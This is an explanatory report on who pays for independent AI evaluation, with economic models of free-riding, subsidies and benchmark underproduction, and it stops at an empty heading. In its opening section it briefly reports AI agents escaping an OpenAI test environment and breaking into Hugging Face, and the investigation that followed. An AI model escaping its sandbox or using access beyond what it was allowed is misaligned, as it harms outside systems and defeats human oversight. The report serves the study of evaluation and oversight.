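# Who pays for independent evaluation of AI, and whether free findings lead to too little of it

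## Who evaluates AI from outside, and who pays

Third-party evaluation is the testing or review of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by an evaluator, a person or organisation that neither built the system nor sells it. The evaluator's findings are any results that somebody else could use, such as a measured capability, a flaw or a failed safeguard. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, also test their own, but outsiders add specialist knowledge and new ways of probing a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Researchers also told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world.

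The field is small and young. Its best-known member is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Four years later, it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Demand for such organisations jumped in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In September, executives of six large technology companies, including OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House document with a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping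 into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators.

### What evaluators do, and what it takes

Most outside evaluation takes the form of benchmarks, red-teaming, incident investigations or audits. These differ in how much access the developer must give and how much the evaluator must spend.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score and compare AI systems. For a model already on sale, an evaluator can run one with the access that any customer has. An unreleased model is another matter, as is the question of what a model could do with its safeguards off. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the working text that a model produces on the way to its answer. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and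 OpenAI had to approve the write-up.)

Much of the cost of a benchmark comes before anyone runs it. Experts have to write the tasks and decide what counts as a correct answer. They may also have to keep the tasks secret, since developers can train a model on the answers to public ones. According to Inc. Russia, Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on legal, financial and programming work, keeps its tasks private for this reason. Another cost is having people do the same tasks, so that the evaluator can compare the machine with them. These comparisons are getting harder to make. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time a person takes over each task.

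Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, for instance by getting past its safeguards. Anyone with an account can red-team a public model, but doing so may break the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Deeper testing needs the developer's help. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company let outside testers in cybersecurity and biology use its models both with and without safeguards. It also asked subject specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model that refuses no request, and to score how much the model would help an expert or a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the specialists judge the model's usefulness and do not attack a particular safeguard. The main expense of both is the time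 of people with rare expertise.

Outside evaluators can lack the computing power to run a test at all. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious person could make it through further training. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and invited outsiders to review its methods and results, saying that few organisations other than the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to run them. The reviewers got some of the procedure changed, but they had no independent results to compare with OpenAI's.

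An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. Under METR's proposed approach, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The amount of material can be very large. In its own forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To investigate the incident, METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They focused on one week in July and left out earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation.

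OpenAI spent 3 million GPU hours investigating the incident, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models.) Chip time can't be compared directly with days of human work, but a rough price gives a sense of scale. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, OpenAI used about $6 million of computing on this one incident. METR, a nonprofit, estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in all of 2026.

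An evaluator who checks a developer against a fixed standard is usually called an auditor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, set out four levels of assurance that an audit might provide. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's framework, which has 47 co-authors, is based on the argument that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information the developer does not publish. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to commission audits.

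Outside evaluators can do much of this work as embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Six METR employees began working this way at Anthropic in October 2026, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The resources on offer include source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

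Embedded evaluators may see less than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

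Deeper access also raises security costs, because the evaluator has to guard the developer's secrets. METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, from published results up to details of how companies train their models, and isolates the more sensitive ones. After two security incidents in the spring of 2026, it hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time engineer and bought more help from consultants. Smaller evaluators have fewer people to defend against the same attackers.

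Staff may be the scarcest input. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard. Emma Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most people capable of evaluating the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. If she is right, more money for evaluators will not immediately produce more evaluation.

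### Where the money comes from

Evaluators draw on five sources of funding or in-kind support. METR, for example, relies on donations, has a small government contract and gets free access to AI models from their developers. The table gives a recent example of each source. The figures measure different things, so they can't be added up or used to rank the sources.

| Source | Example | Recent figure | Reported by |
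|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months, announced in August 2026, against $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | CNBC |
| Investors | Vals AI | $40 million funding round, August 2026 | CNBC |
| Developers' fees | Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for embedded evaluators | At least $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture over five years, for AI safety in general | Tom's Guide |
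| Free model use | A developer's credits to METR | About $600,000 worth, which thieves used up in three weeks | METR |
| Government budgets | European AI Office's contract with METR | "A small part" of METR's income | METR |

Donations to METR have risen steeply, though its two figures may overstate the rise. One is a commitment, which donors may pay over several years, while the 2024 figure counts contributions in a single year. Large gifts also arrive unevenly. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research institute, announced that philanthropists had committed about $38 million to its joint project with METR. Other evaluators have had more trouble keeping donors. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reports that the evaluator, then a nonprofit, was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and that its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.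 Apollo Research has since announced that it is becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investment and make profits but has a public purpose written into its charter.

Investors fund an evaluator because they expect customers to pay it later, so it matters who those customers are. Vals AI's customers are largely the developers whose models it tests. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance test, according to Inc. Russia. But a developer can switch to a more lenient evaluator, which a student cannot easily do.

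Companies commonly choose and pay the evaluators who assess them, an arrangement called developer-pays. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and reports that some decline the money. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, and Tom's Guide noted that the two companies already had a joint business group before this work began. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

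Free model use is harder to classify. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, and a large evaluation uses many of them. In March 2026 somebody stole the key to one of METR's accounts and ran up usage that would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not given METR free access. METR said its staff failed to notice partly because free tokens came with no natural spending limit, and partly because they were used to running large volumes, which implies that METR's own use is large too.

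OpenAI and METR classify free model use differently. OpenAI lists credits for model use as a form of compensation, alongside cash. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit accepts no compensation for assessing risks, and it discloses the free tokens it receives separately. Both are open about the facts, but an evaluator that could not afford the tokens at full price still depends to some degree on the developer's goodwill.

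Governments pay for evaluation through their own institutes, contracts and grants. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, as Hatheway explained. Government funds can also include private money. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research*, the company gave $7.5 million to a fund that the British institute had created, though that fund supports research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and not evaluation as such.

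Several people in the field would like to see pooled funding, in which many payers contribute to one fund and someone other than the evaluated company chooses the evaluator. CNBC quoted a passage in which Anthropic, while itself paying Accenture, wrote that the money should come "from pooled or government sources" in the long term.

### Who can use a finding for free

A public good is something that one person's use does not use up and that people cannot easily keep others from using. If one household on a dark lane puts up a lamp at its own expense, the neighbours can walk home by the light without leaving less of it for the owner, who has no practical way to keep it from them. If a neighbour who was about to buy a lamp for the same stretch now keeps her money, she is free-riding, which means using what others have paid to produce while contributing less than one would if it were not available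 free. She has done nothing wrong, and one lamp may be enough. But if every household expects another to buy the lamp, the lane stays dark, even though together they would gladly have paid for it.

Once an evaluator publishes a finding, such as that a model helps with a cyberattack or that a safeguard fails, anyone can read it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The evaluator could instead keep the finding confidential or sell it to subscribers. The tasks behind a finding are less durable than the finding itself, because a benchmark can lose its value once developers have trained their models on the answers.

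Other evaluators can use a finding instead of repeating the work, and funders often want this. The project that RAND and METR began in 2024 was meant to share its methods so that others could build on them and new organisations could start more cheaply. Free methods increase the total amount of evaluation when evaluators use them to test something new, but free findings reduce it when an evaluator relies on them and skips a check it would otherwise have run, which might have caught a mistake.

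Developers can learn from tests of competitors' systems and adopt ideas they did not pay for. METR prototyped a way for developers to increase their safeguards as their models' measured abilities grow, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. A developer that reads about a flaw in a rival's system can check its own systems for the same flaw at little cost. It can also decide that outsiders are already covering the subject and spend less on it.

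Governments and customers make up the remaining group. METR publishes its research for free so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Businesses use Vals AI's results to decide which model to buy, according to Inc. Russia, while the models' developers pay for the tests. A ministry that can read a careful published evaluation has less reason to set up its own testing team.

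These are all cases of free use, which doesn't by itself establish free-riding. Establishing that would require knowing what readers would have paid for or produced if the findings had not been free, which nobody can observe directly. METR's recent fundraising also gives some reason for caution, since donors gave more after its free findings became widely known.

### How much evaluation, and how good

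The amount of evaluation that gets done depends on money, staff, computing and access. Its quality depends on whether evaluators search thoroughly, look where problems are likely, and report what they find even when the developer dislikes it. Measures that improve either the amount or the quality can worsen the other.

Charging developers is the most obvious way to pay for more evaluation, since they have the money and an interest in the result, but it also gives evaluators a reason to please them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, expects evaluators who depend on large developers' money to "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. More evaluations of that kind could be worse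 than fewer, because readers would trust them more than they should.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money protects its independence but has to find donors, which takes its leaders' time away from testing. Selling findings to subscribers would bring in money from people who now read them for free, but it would keep the findings from everyone else, including outside researchers who might have spotted an error. Pooled funding is meant to avoid these trade-offs by letting developers pay without choosing who evaluates them. But each developer would benefit most if only the others paid, so the pool may well stay small unless contributions are compulsory.

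## Models of free-riding on published findings

Economists have several models of the temptation to let others pay, which could reduce evaluation itself as well as contributions to a pool of money. Most describe donors, volunteers or firms in general, and only a few deal with AI. The models show what has to be true for free findings to reduce the amount of evaluation. They cannot predict how much AI evaluation will take place, because nobody has measured what a finding is worth to the organisations that read it, so worked examples have to use invented values.

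### The basic effort model

Suppose that n evaluators can all look for the same flaw in an AI system. Each puts in some effort, which could stand for staff time or computing, and E is the total effort of the whole group. The chance that somebody finds the flaw is

1 − exp(−E),

where exp(−E) is the chance that everybody misses it. Each extra unit of effort cuts the chance of a miss by the same proportion, so the early work helps a lot and later work helps less. Once somebody finds the flaw and publishes it, every evaluator gains b. Effort costs c per unit, and whoever puts it in bears the cost. An evaluator who puts in effort e therefore ends up with

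b(1 − exp(−E)) − ce.

A little more effort brings this evaluator a gain of b·exp(−E) per unit. It will keep searching as long as that is more than c, and stop when the two are equal, which happens at

E = ln(b/c),

where ln is the natural logarithm. (If b is smaller than c, nobody searches at all.) The number of evaluators does not appear in this formula. Five evaluators acting separately do as much searching in total as one would have done alone.

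The evaluators would do more if they decided together. A unit of effort benefits all n of them, so the group should continue until nb·exp(−E) equals c, which gives E = ln(nb/c). If b is 4, c is 1 and n is 5, evaluators acting separately supply ln 4, or about 1.39 units of effort, and find the flaw 75 percent of the time. Acting together, they would supply ln 20, or about 3.00 units, and find it 95 percent of the time. They therefore miss the flaw five times as often when they act separately, and in general n times as often.

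This is free-riding in the strict sense. An evaluator with no one to rely on would put in 1.39 units, while each of five evaluators splitting the work equally would put in 0.28. In the model, one evaluator could also do all the work while the other four do nothing, and none of the five would want to change its behaviour. If one evaluator values the finding more than the others do, this is the only possible outcome, because that evaluator would keep searching after the others would stop. The 95 percent figure is based only on the benefit to the evaluators, so the best amount of searching is higher if the public also gains from the finding.

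### Adding a reward for the finder

Evaluators get something from a finding that their readers don't, which is the credit for having made it. To model this, add a reward r for finding the flaw, which the evaluators split in proportion to their effort. Extra effort now pays in two more ways, since it makes it likelier that anyone earns the reward and also takes a larger share of it away from the others. When all evaluators put in the same effort, they stop at the point where

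b·exp(−E) + r[((n − 1)/n)·(1 − exp(−E))/E + exp(−E)/n] = c.

With the same values as before, the left side at the joint optimum is 0.2 + 0.264r. This equals 1 when the reward r is about 3, so a reward of that size restores the joint optimum. A larger reward overshoots it.

| Arrangement | Total effort | Chance of finding the flaw | Net gain to the five evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides separately, no reward | 1.39 | 75% | 13.6 |
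| The five decide jointly | 3.00 | 95% | 16.0 |
| Reward of 3 | 2.98 | 95% | 16.0 |
| Reward of 6 | 4.95 | 99% | 14.9 |
| Reward of 8 | 6.45 | 99.8% | 13.5 |

The net gain is the benefit of the finding to all five minus the cost of their effort. It leaves out the reward, on the assumption that someone else gives up what the finder gains. At a reward of 8, the evaluators find the flaw almost every time, but they spend so much effort competing for the credit that they are slightly worse off as a group than with no reward.

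The best reward is about as large as the entire cost of the effort it prompts. Credit for a dramatic finding may well be worth that much to a small evaluator, but credit for a careful search that found nothing is probably worth much less. Nobody sets the size of the reward from publication, so it would match the best size only by luck. A bug bounty, a payment a company offers for reports of flaws, works similarly except that the company chooses the amount.

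### When one evaluator is enough

In the effort model, more searching always helps a little, but some jobs need doing only once. Once one evaluator has pointed out an obvious error in a developer's published safety test, a second letter saying the same thing adds nothing. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this kind of situation as a game. Each of n players can either volunteer, at a cost of c, or do nothing. If at least one volunteers, everybody gains b; otherwise, nobody gains anything. Volunteering is the better choice only for a player who expects that no one else will.

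Suppose that the players are all alike and choose at the same time without talking to each other. In equilibrium each does nothing with some probability q, and q has to leave every player indifferent between the two choices. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. A player who does nothing gets b unless all n − 1 others do nothing as well, which makes doing nothing worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. The two are equal when q^(n−1) = c/b, and it follows that the chance of nobody acting is

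q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If volunteering costs a quarter of what it is worth to each player, the formula gives these results:

| Number of evaluators | Chance that a given evaluator acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 4 | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 43% |

A single evaluator would always act, because the cost is lower than the benefit. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 25 percent. Large groups therefore do worse than small ones here, whereas in the effort model total effort stays the same whatever the size of the group. Each player's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if it did the job alone. Diekmann also found that the payoffs in this equilibrium are very low.

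With ten evaluators, two or more of them do the same job 43 percent of the time (last column), and nobody does it 21 percent of the time. Seeing a lot of duplicated work therefore doesn't show that free-riding isn't a problem. In this model, duplication and neglect both come from a lack of coordination, and both disappear if everyone knows in advance who is responsible. A funder could stop the duplication by collecting offers from volunteers and picking only one to do the work, but *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that the chance of nobody offering still rises with the size of the group.

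### Waiting to see what others find

An evaluator can wait, read what others have reported, and then decide whether to spend its own money. Economists study this as strategic experimentation. In the standard model, several players repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option with an unknown one, and all of them see the result of every trial.

Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) identified two opposing effects on how much players experiment. Players experiment less because they can learn from others' trials instead of running their own. But an encouraging result may persuade others to experiment too, and the player who went first will then learn from their trials. This gives players a reason to experiment more, which Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect.

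Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps, in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), studied a case closer to a search for a flaw. The risky option either succeeds from time to time or never does. One success proves that it is the first kind, while each failure makes the players a bit more pessimistic. The encouragement effect disappears in this case because failures only discourage the other players and a success leaves nothing more to find out. The players give up at the same level of pessimism as one player would alone, although the group would do better if they continued for longer.

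Using the earlier values, suppose there is an even chance that a flaw exists, and evaluators can stop paying as soon as one of them finds it. An evaluator that cares only about its own gain of 4 per finding will search until the chance that there is a flaw falls to 25 percent, when a unit of effort returns no more than it costs. A group that counts the gain to all five will continue until the chance is 5 percent. If there is a flaw, the separate evaluators find it about 67 percent of the time and the group about 95 percent of the time.

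Keller, Rady and Cripps also found that the players learn too slowly, because each would rather let somebody else experiment. They do better when they share the experimenting more evenly, for instance by taking turns.

These models assume that evaluators can see each other's failed searches. In practice, an evaluator may publish the flaws it finds but not the searches that found nothing. Other evaluators then stay too optimistic about finding flaws in the same places and may search them again. Publishing failed searches would save them that effort, but it would also give them a reason to stop looking sooner.

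### Sharing between firms that protect themselves

Developers are in a somewhat different position from evaluators, because each has its own systems to protect and can apply some of what its rivals learn. Computer security researchers have studied this situation for longer than AI researchers have. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that spend money on security and also share information about it. In the model, each firm spends less when the others share with it, but the firms aren't necessarily less secure, because shared information replaces some of the spending.

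In a variant of the effort model, five firms each protect their own system, with b at 4 and c at 1 as before, but half of every firm's effort also helps each of the others. If all five put in effort e, each has protection of 3e, its own effort plus half of what the four others put in. Each firm wants protection of ln 4, so it needs only 0.46 units of its own effort, compared with 1.39 without sharing. It still has a 75 percent chance of catching the problem, with a third of the effort. The five could do better by agreeing to put in more effort, and the best level for the group would raise that chance to about 92 percent.

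A fall in spending after firms begin to share information is not by itself a sign of harm. It would be harmful if protection also fell, and Gordon and colleagues found that protection can rise or fall depending on the shape of the costs and benefits. They also pointed out that each firm has a reason to accept what others share while withholding its own information, unless it has some incentive to share.

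In the United States, the federal government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which firms tell each other about security breaches. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled firms that compete for customers. Their conclusion is more hopeful than the free-riding argument, because in their model sharing and spending reinforce each other, so firms that share more also invest more. The disagreement between these models seems to depend on whether one firm's information replaces another firm's spending or makes it more productive, and the same question arises for evaluators.

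### Why public money may not add to the total

If private evaluators do too little, a government could pay for more. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, explained why that may have less effect than expected. Suppose three foundations give evaluators a total of $20 million, in gifts of $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. The government then taxes each foundation $1 million and gives the $3 million to the same evaluators. If the foundations care only about the total and about what they have left for other purposes, each will cut its gift by $1 million. Each then has as much left as before, the evaluators still receive $20 million, and no foundation has a reason to change its gift further. Economists call this result neutrality, and they call the fall in private giving crowding out.

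In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this result and the work that followed it, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain when neutrality fails. It holds only if the government moves money among people who already contribute and all of them continue to do so. If the government took $5 million from each of the three foundations, the one that gave $4 million could not cut its gift enough to offset this, and the total would rise. The total would also rise if the money came from people who had never given anything. Most taxpayers have never donated to an AI evaluator, so government grants should add something to the total, though less than their full value if existing donors cut back in response.

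Faias and colleagues also reported that when there are many potential contributors, only the richest contribute. They noted that everyone can gain when contributors subsidise one another's costs or receive small matching grants.

The effort model shows why a subsidy can work where a grant of extra searching does not. If a government supplies one unit of searching itself, the five evaluators cut their own total from 1.39 units to 0.39, and the chance of finding the flaw stays at 75 percent. The government would have to supply 3 units to reach 95 percent, and by then the evaluators would have stopped searching. If it instead pays 80 percent of the cost of every unit, each evaluator's cost falls to 0.2 per unit, and together they search until the total reaches 3 units. The subsidy lowers the cost of an extra hour of work, whereas the grant only reduces how much work remains. A subsidy does require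 the government to count the hours, which may be hard when an evaluator decides what to count.

These results also depend on donors knowing a good deal about each other. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors keep some facts about themselves private, each dollar of public money can replace exactly a dollar of private money, less than a dollar, or more. The theory therefore doesn't settle how donors to AI evaluators would react to a grant. Finding out would take data on their giving before and after one.

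### Underproduction of benchmarks

The models up to this point are general ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply the public-goods argument directly to AI benchmarks. They are interested in a benchmark's validity, meaning how accurately its scores reflect the real quality of the models. Validity, B, increases with the producer's investment, I. If V(B) is the value of a valid benchmark to everybody and C(I) is the cost, the best level of investment for society is the one at which

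V′(B)·∂B/∂I = C′(I),

so that the last dollar of investment brings just a dollar's worth of value. But a private producer receives only a fraction α of that value, and stops where

αV′(B)·∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Since α is less than 1, the producer stops spending earlier. This is their Proposition 4, and it follows almost immediately if, as is usually assumed, each further dollar brings less value than the one before.

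Depending on the size of α, the proposition is compatible with a slight shortage of good benchmarks or a complete absence of them. Esposito and Zhang do not estimate α and leave its value to future research. In the worked example, where a flaw matters to five evaluators who each gain 4, the total value of finding it is 20. A single producer who captures half of that would search until the chance of success was 90 percent. One who captures a fifth would stop at 75 percent, as the separate evaluators do, and one who captures a twentieth would not start.

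It is also not quite a model of free-riding, because it has only one producer, so nobody cuts back because of what another producer has published. A company that reads the scores but would never have built its own benchmark takes away a producer's incentive only by not paying. Proposition 4 supports the claim that the market will produce too few good benchmarks, but the effort model is still needed to argue that evaluators hold back because of each other.

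A producer can raise α by charging developers, as Vals AI does, but may then have to please them. Tsoy (2026) models a similar gap among developers in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where a company that sells an AI model to other businesses may invest too little in its safety because its fees don't capture the full benefit. But the competing businesses that buy the model generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. This resembles the overshoot from a large finder's reward, since in both cases some of the spending goes into taking business or credit from rivals.

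Esposito and Zhang describe another effect that the simpler models miss, in which companies respond to poor public benchmarks by testing AI systems privately before using them. What one company learns is hard for another to use, so the world may spend a great deal on evaluation and still have little that anyone can share. Total spending would therefore overstate how much the public learns, although counting only public evaluations would leave out the private testing.

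### Publishing capability research and safety findings

Free-riding reduces the supply of published findings, which is a problem when the world needs more of them but could help when there are too many. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models research that makes AI systems more capable, where moving too fast may be dangerous. Three developers each decide how much of their computing to spend on this research. Moving faster improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies. Each developer takes into account only its own third of the risk it adds.

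Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger for a developer to accept it. If the developers followed a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough, which is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For a developer in a race, the figure is 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.75 points come from discounting future profits and ignoring two thirds of the danger, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. With Gan's illustrative inputs, racing developers get through the most dangerous stage of AI progress in 18 months, while under the common rule they would take 69.

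If all three developers publish their capability findings at once, they work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and the contest for the prize no longer rewards speed. (Gan uses "capability findings" to mean research results that help to build stronger models, not an outside evaluator's measurements of what a model can do.) Any developer's research moves all three forward, so each developer has to take into account all the danger its research adds. The developers slow down to the pace they would have agreed on.

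Gan doesn't extend this result to safety findings. He writes that publishing them would have different effects, but those effects don't appear in his model because each developer's safety work stays at 5 percent of its computing, whatever the developer publishes.

Publishing findings can lead developers to do less safety work and still leave everyone safer. Suppose that each unit of safety effort reduces the danger from a system by the same proportion as in the effort model, that the three systems are equally dangerous, and that each developer considers the total danger before any safety work as bad as spending 12 units of effort. If the developers keep their findings private, each works only on its own system and stops when that system's danger has fallen to a quarter of its original level. Together they spend 4.16 units. If they publish everything, every unit protects all three systems,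 and they stop when the danger has fallen to a twelfth of its original level. Together they then spend 2.48 units, less than the 3.58 that would be best for the three of them.

The result depends on the assumption that a safety finding about one developer's system is just as useful to other developers. That seems reasonable for a general method of testing safeguards, but less so for a flaw in one particular model.

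Gan says real publication would fall short of the ideal in his model because developers publish with a delay, they keep some research private, and rivals abroad can read what they publish. He took the model's probabilities of catastrophe from other people's scenarios, so its figures illustrate how the incentives work and aren't forecasts.

### Where the free-riding argument is weakest

Findings lose value over time because developers replace a model after some months, and a measurement of the old one may not apply to its successor. If a finding loses its value for everybody at the same time, free-riding persists. Because the finding is worth less, separate evaluators and a group acting together would both search less, but n separate evaluators would still miss the flaw n times as often as the group. The gap narrows if readers lose more than the finder does because they hear about the flaw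 late. If a finding is worth 4 to whoever makes it and 2 to each evaluator who reads about it afterwards, the extra value to the finder works exactly like a reward. Five separate evaluators then find the flaw about 87 percent of the time, which closes most of the gap to the joint optimum of about 92 percent. The faster findings go stale, the less evaluators gain from waiting for someone else's.

Benchmarks expire too, partly because developers train on published tasks. In Esposito and Zhang's model, validity also declines as AI models improve, and only new investment restores it. Their example is SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding on which AI systems passed the human score within 18 months of its introduction. They recommend that benchmark makers keep the current questions private, as Vals AI does, while publishing how they write the questions and who oversees the work. If an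 evaluator follows this advice, its scores are free to everyone, but other evaluators have to write their own questions to produce new scores, so there is less to free-ride on.

It also means that somebody has to keep paying, and the price may be going up. Esposito and Zhang argue that as AI models improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish them, and few experts can write those. Their evidence is pay data from micro1, which hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. The premium over people's main-job pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This is consistent with a shortage of experts but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't measure how much a good benchmark is worth to society.

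The effort model also treats one evaluator's hour of work as interchangeable with another's. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives two reasons for developers to work together that are in tension. Testing each other's systems helps to avoid blind spots that only one company has, and exchanging methods avoids redundant work. Suppose a test misses a flaw 25 percent of the time. Adding a second test with the same miss rate but a completely different method would reduce the misses to about 6 percent, while a second test that copied the first one's method could miss the same flaws. An evaluator who reads a published result and decides not to run its own test may therefore be skipping useful or useless work, depending on the method it would have used.

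Findings can also make further work cheaper. If a published attack on one model halves the cost of looking for a similar weakness in another, evaluators who act separately will find that weakness 87.5 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. Free findings then lead to more evaluation. The free-riding argument applies only when one evaluator's result replaces another's. This is more likely when a report says a model passed its tests, which gives others a reason to look elsewhere, than when it says the model failed, which tends to attract more evaluators.

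Access is expensive even when findings are free, because an evaluator has to pay for lawyers, secure computers and a long negotiation with the developer before it can start. Suppose this is a fixed cost. In the worked example, a lone evaluator gains 1.61 from searching, after paying for its effort. If access costs more than that, nobody starts, although the five evaluators together would gain as much as 16. If access costs less, one evaluator starts and the others don't follow, because by the time it stops, an extra hour of their own work would bring them no more than it costs. Each would prefer another to pay for access, which brings back the volunteer's dilemma. Lowering the cost of access, for example with a safe harbour for outside testers, could therefore bring in evaluation that free information alone would not.

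Models of free-riding are harder to test on real data because developers decide who gets access to their AI systems. An organisation outside the four that OpenAI chose as embedded evaluators can't test OpenAI's unreleased systems from the inside, however much it is willing to spend. If only a few evaluators examine a system, the rest may be relying on their findings, or may not have been given access. A count of evaluations doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and pooled funding would do little to widen access.

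Finally, some evaluators want to do the work themselves. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) uses an experiment to measure how common this preference is. Subjects were put into groups of two to eight, and everyone except one unlucky member received $10. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member would end up with as much money as the giver. One volunteer was enough, and the first to come forward paid. Between 15 and 36 percent of subjects volunteered at the earliest possible moment, which makes sense only for somebody who would rather help than let another person do it. Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that such people are numerous enough to overcome free-riding, unless the task needs many participants.

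In the volunteer's dilemma, whether there are enough enthusiasts to make a difference depends on the size of the group. Suppose that volunteering costs a quarter of its benefit, and that every evaluator has a 15 percent chance of being an enthusiast who always acts. In a group of four, the chance that nobody acts is 16 percent with or without enthusiasts, because the other evaluators count on them and volunteer less often, which cancels out the gain. In a group of twenty, enthusiasts lower that chance from 23 percent to 4. They make a difference only when there are enough of them that the others stop volunteering altogether.

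The share of enthusiasts also depends on cost. In the sessions where the experimenters named givers publicly, it fell from 36 percent to 19 percent when they raised the price of helping from $1 to $4. A thorough evaluation of an advanced AI model can cost millions of dollars, so we can't safely assume that a fifth of potential evaluators would be eager to pay for one. But people who join a nonprofit evaluator have chosen this work, so enthusiasts are probably much more common among them than among the experiment's subjects.

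In the effort model, if one such evaluator values its own work so highly that a unit of effort effectively costs it 0.5 instead of 1, it will search until the chance of finding the flaw is 87.5 percent. The other four will do nothing. If that evaluator runs out of money, the others in the model immediately resume searching until the chance reaches 75 percent. Real evaluators would first have to hire staff and negotiate access, and nobody would be searching in the meantime.

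## Models of how payment shapes an evaluator's effort and honesty

In the free-riding models, an evaluator decides how hard to search but always reports what it finds. But an evaluator paid by the company it tests may have reasons to search less, hide a bad result, or design a test that makes the company look good. Economists have modelled these incentives for auditors and credit rating agencies, and a few researchers have recently done the same for AI. Their models show where a payment scheme fails if everyone acts in their own interest, but most of the numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how often real evaluators do these things.

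### Payment for thorough inspection

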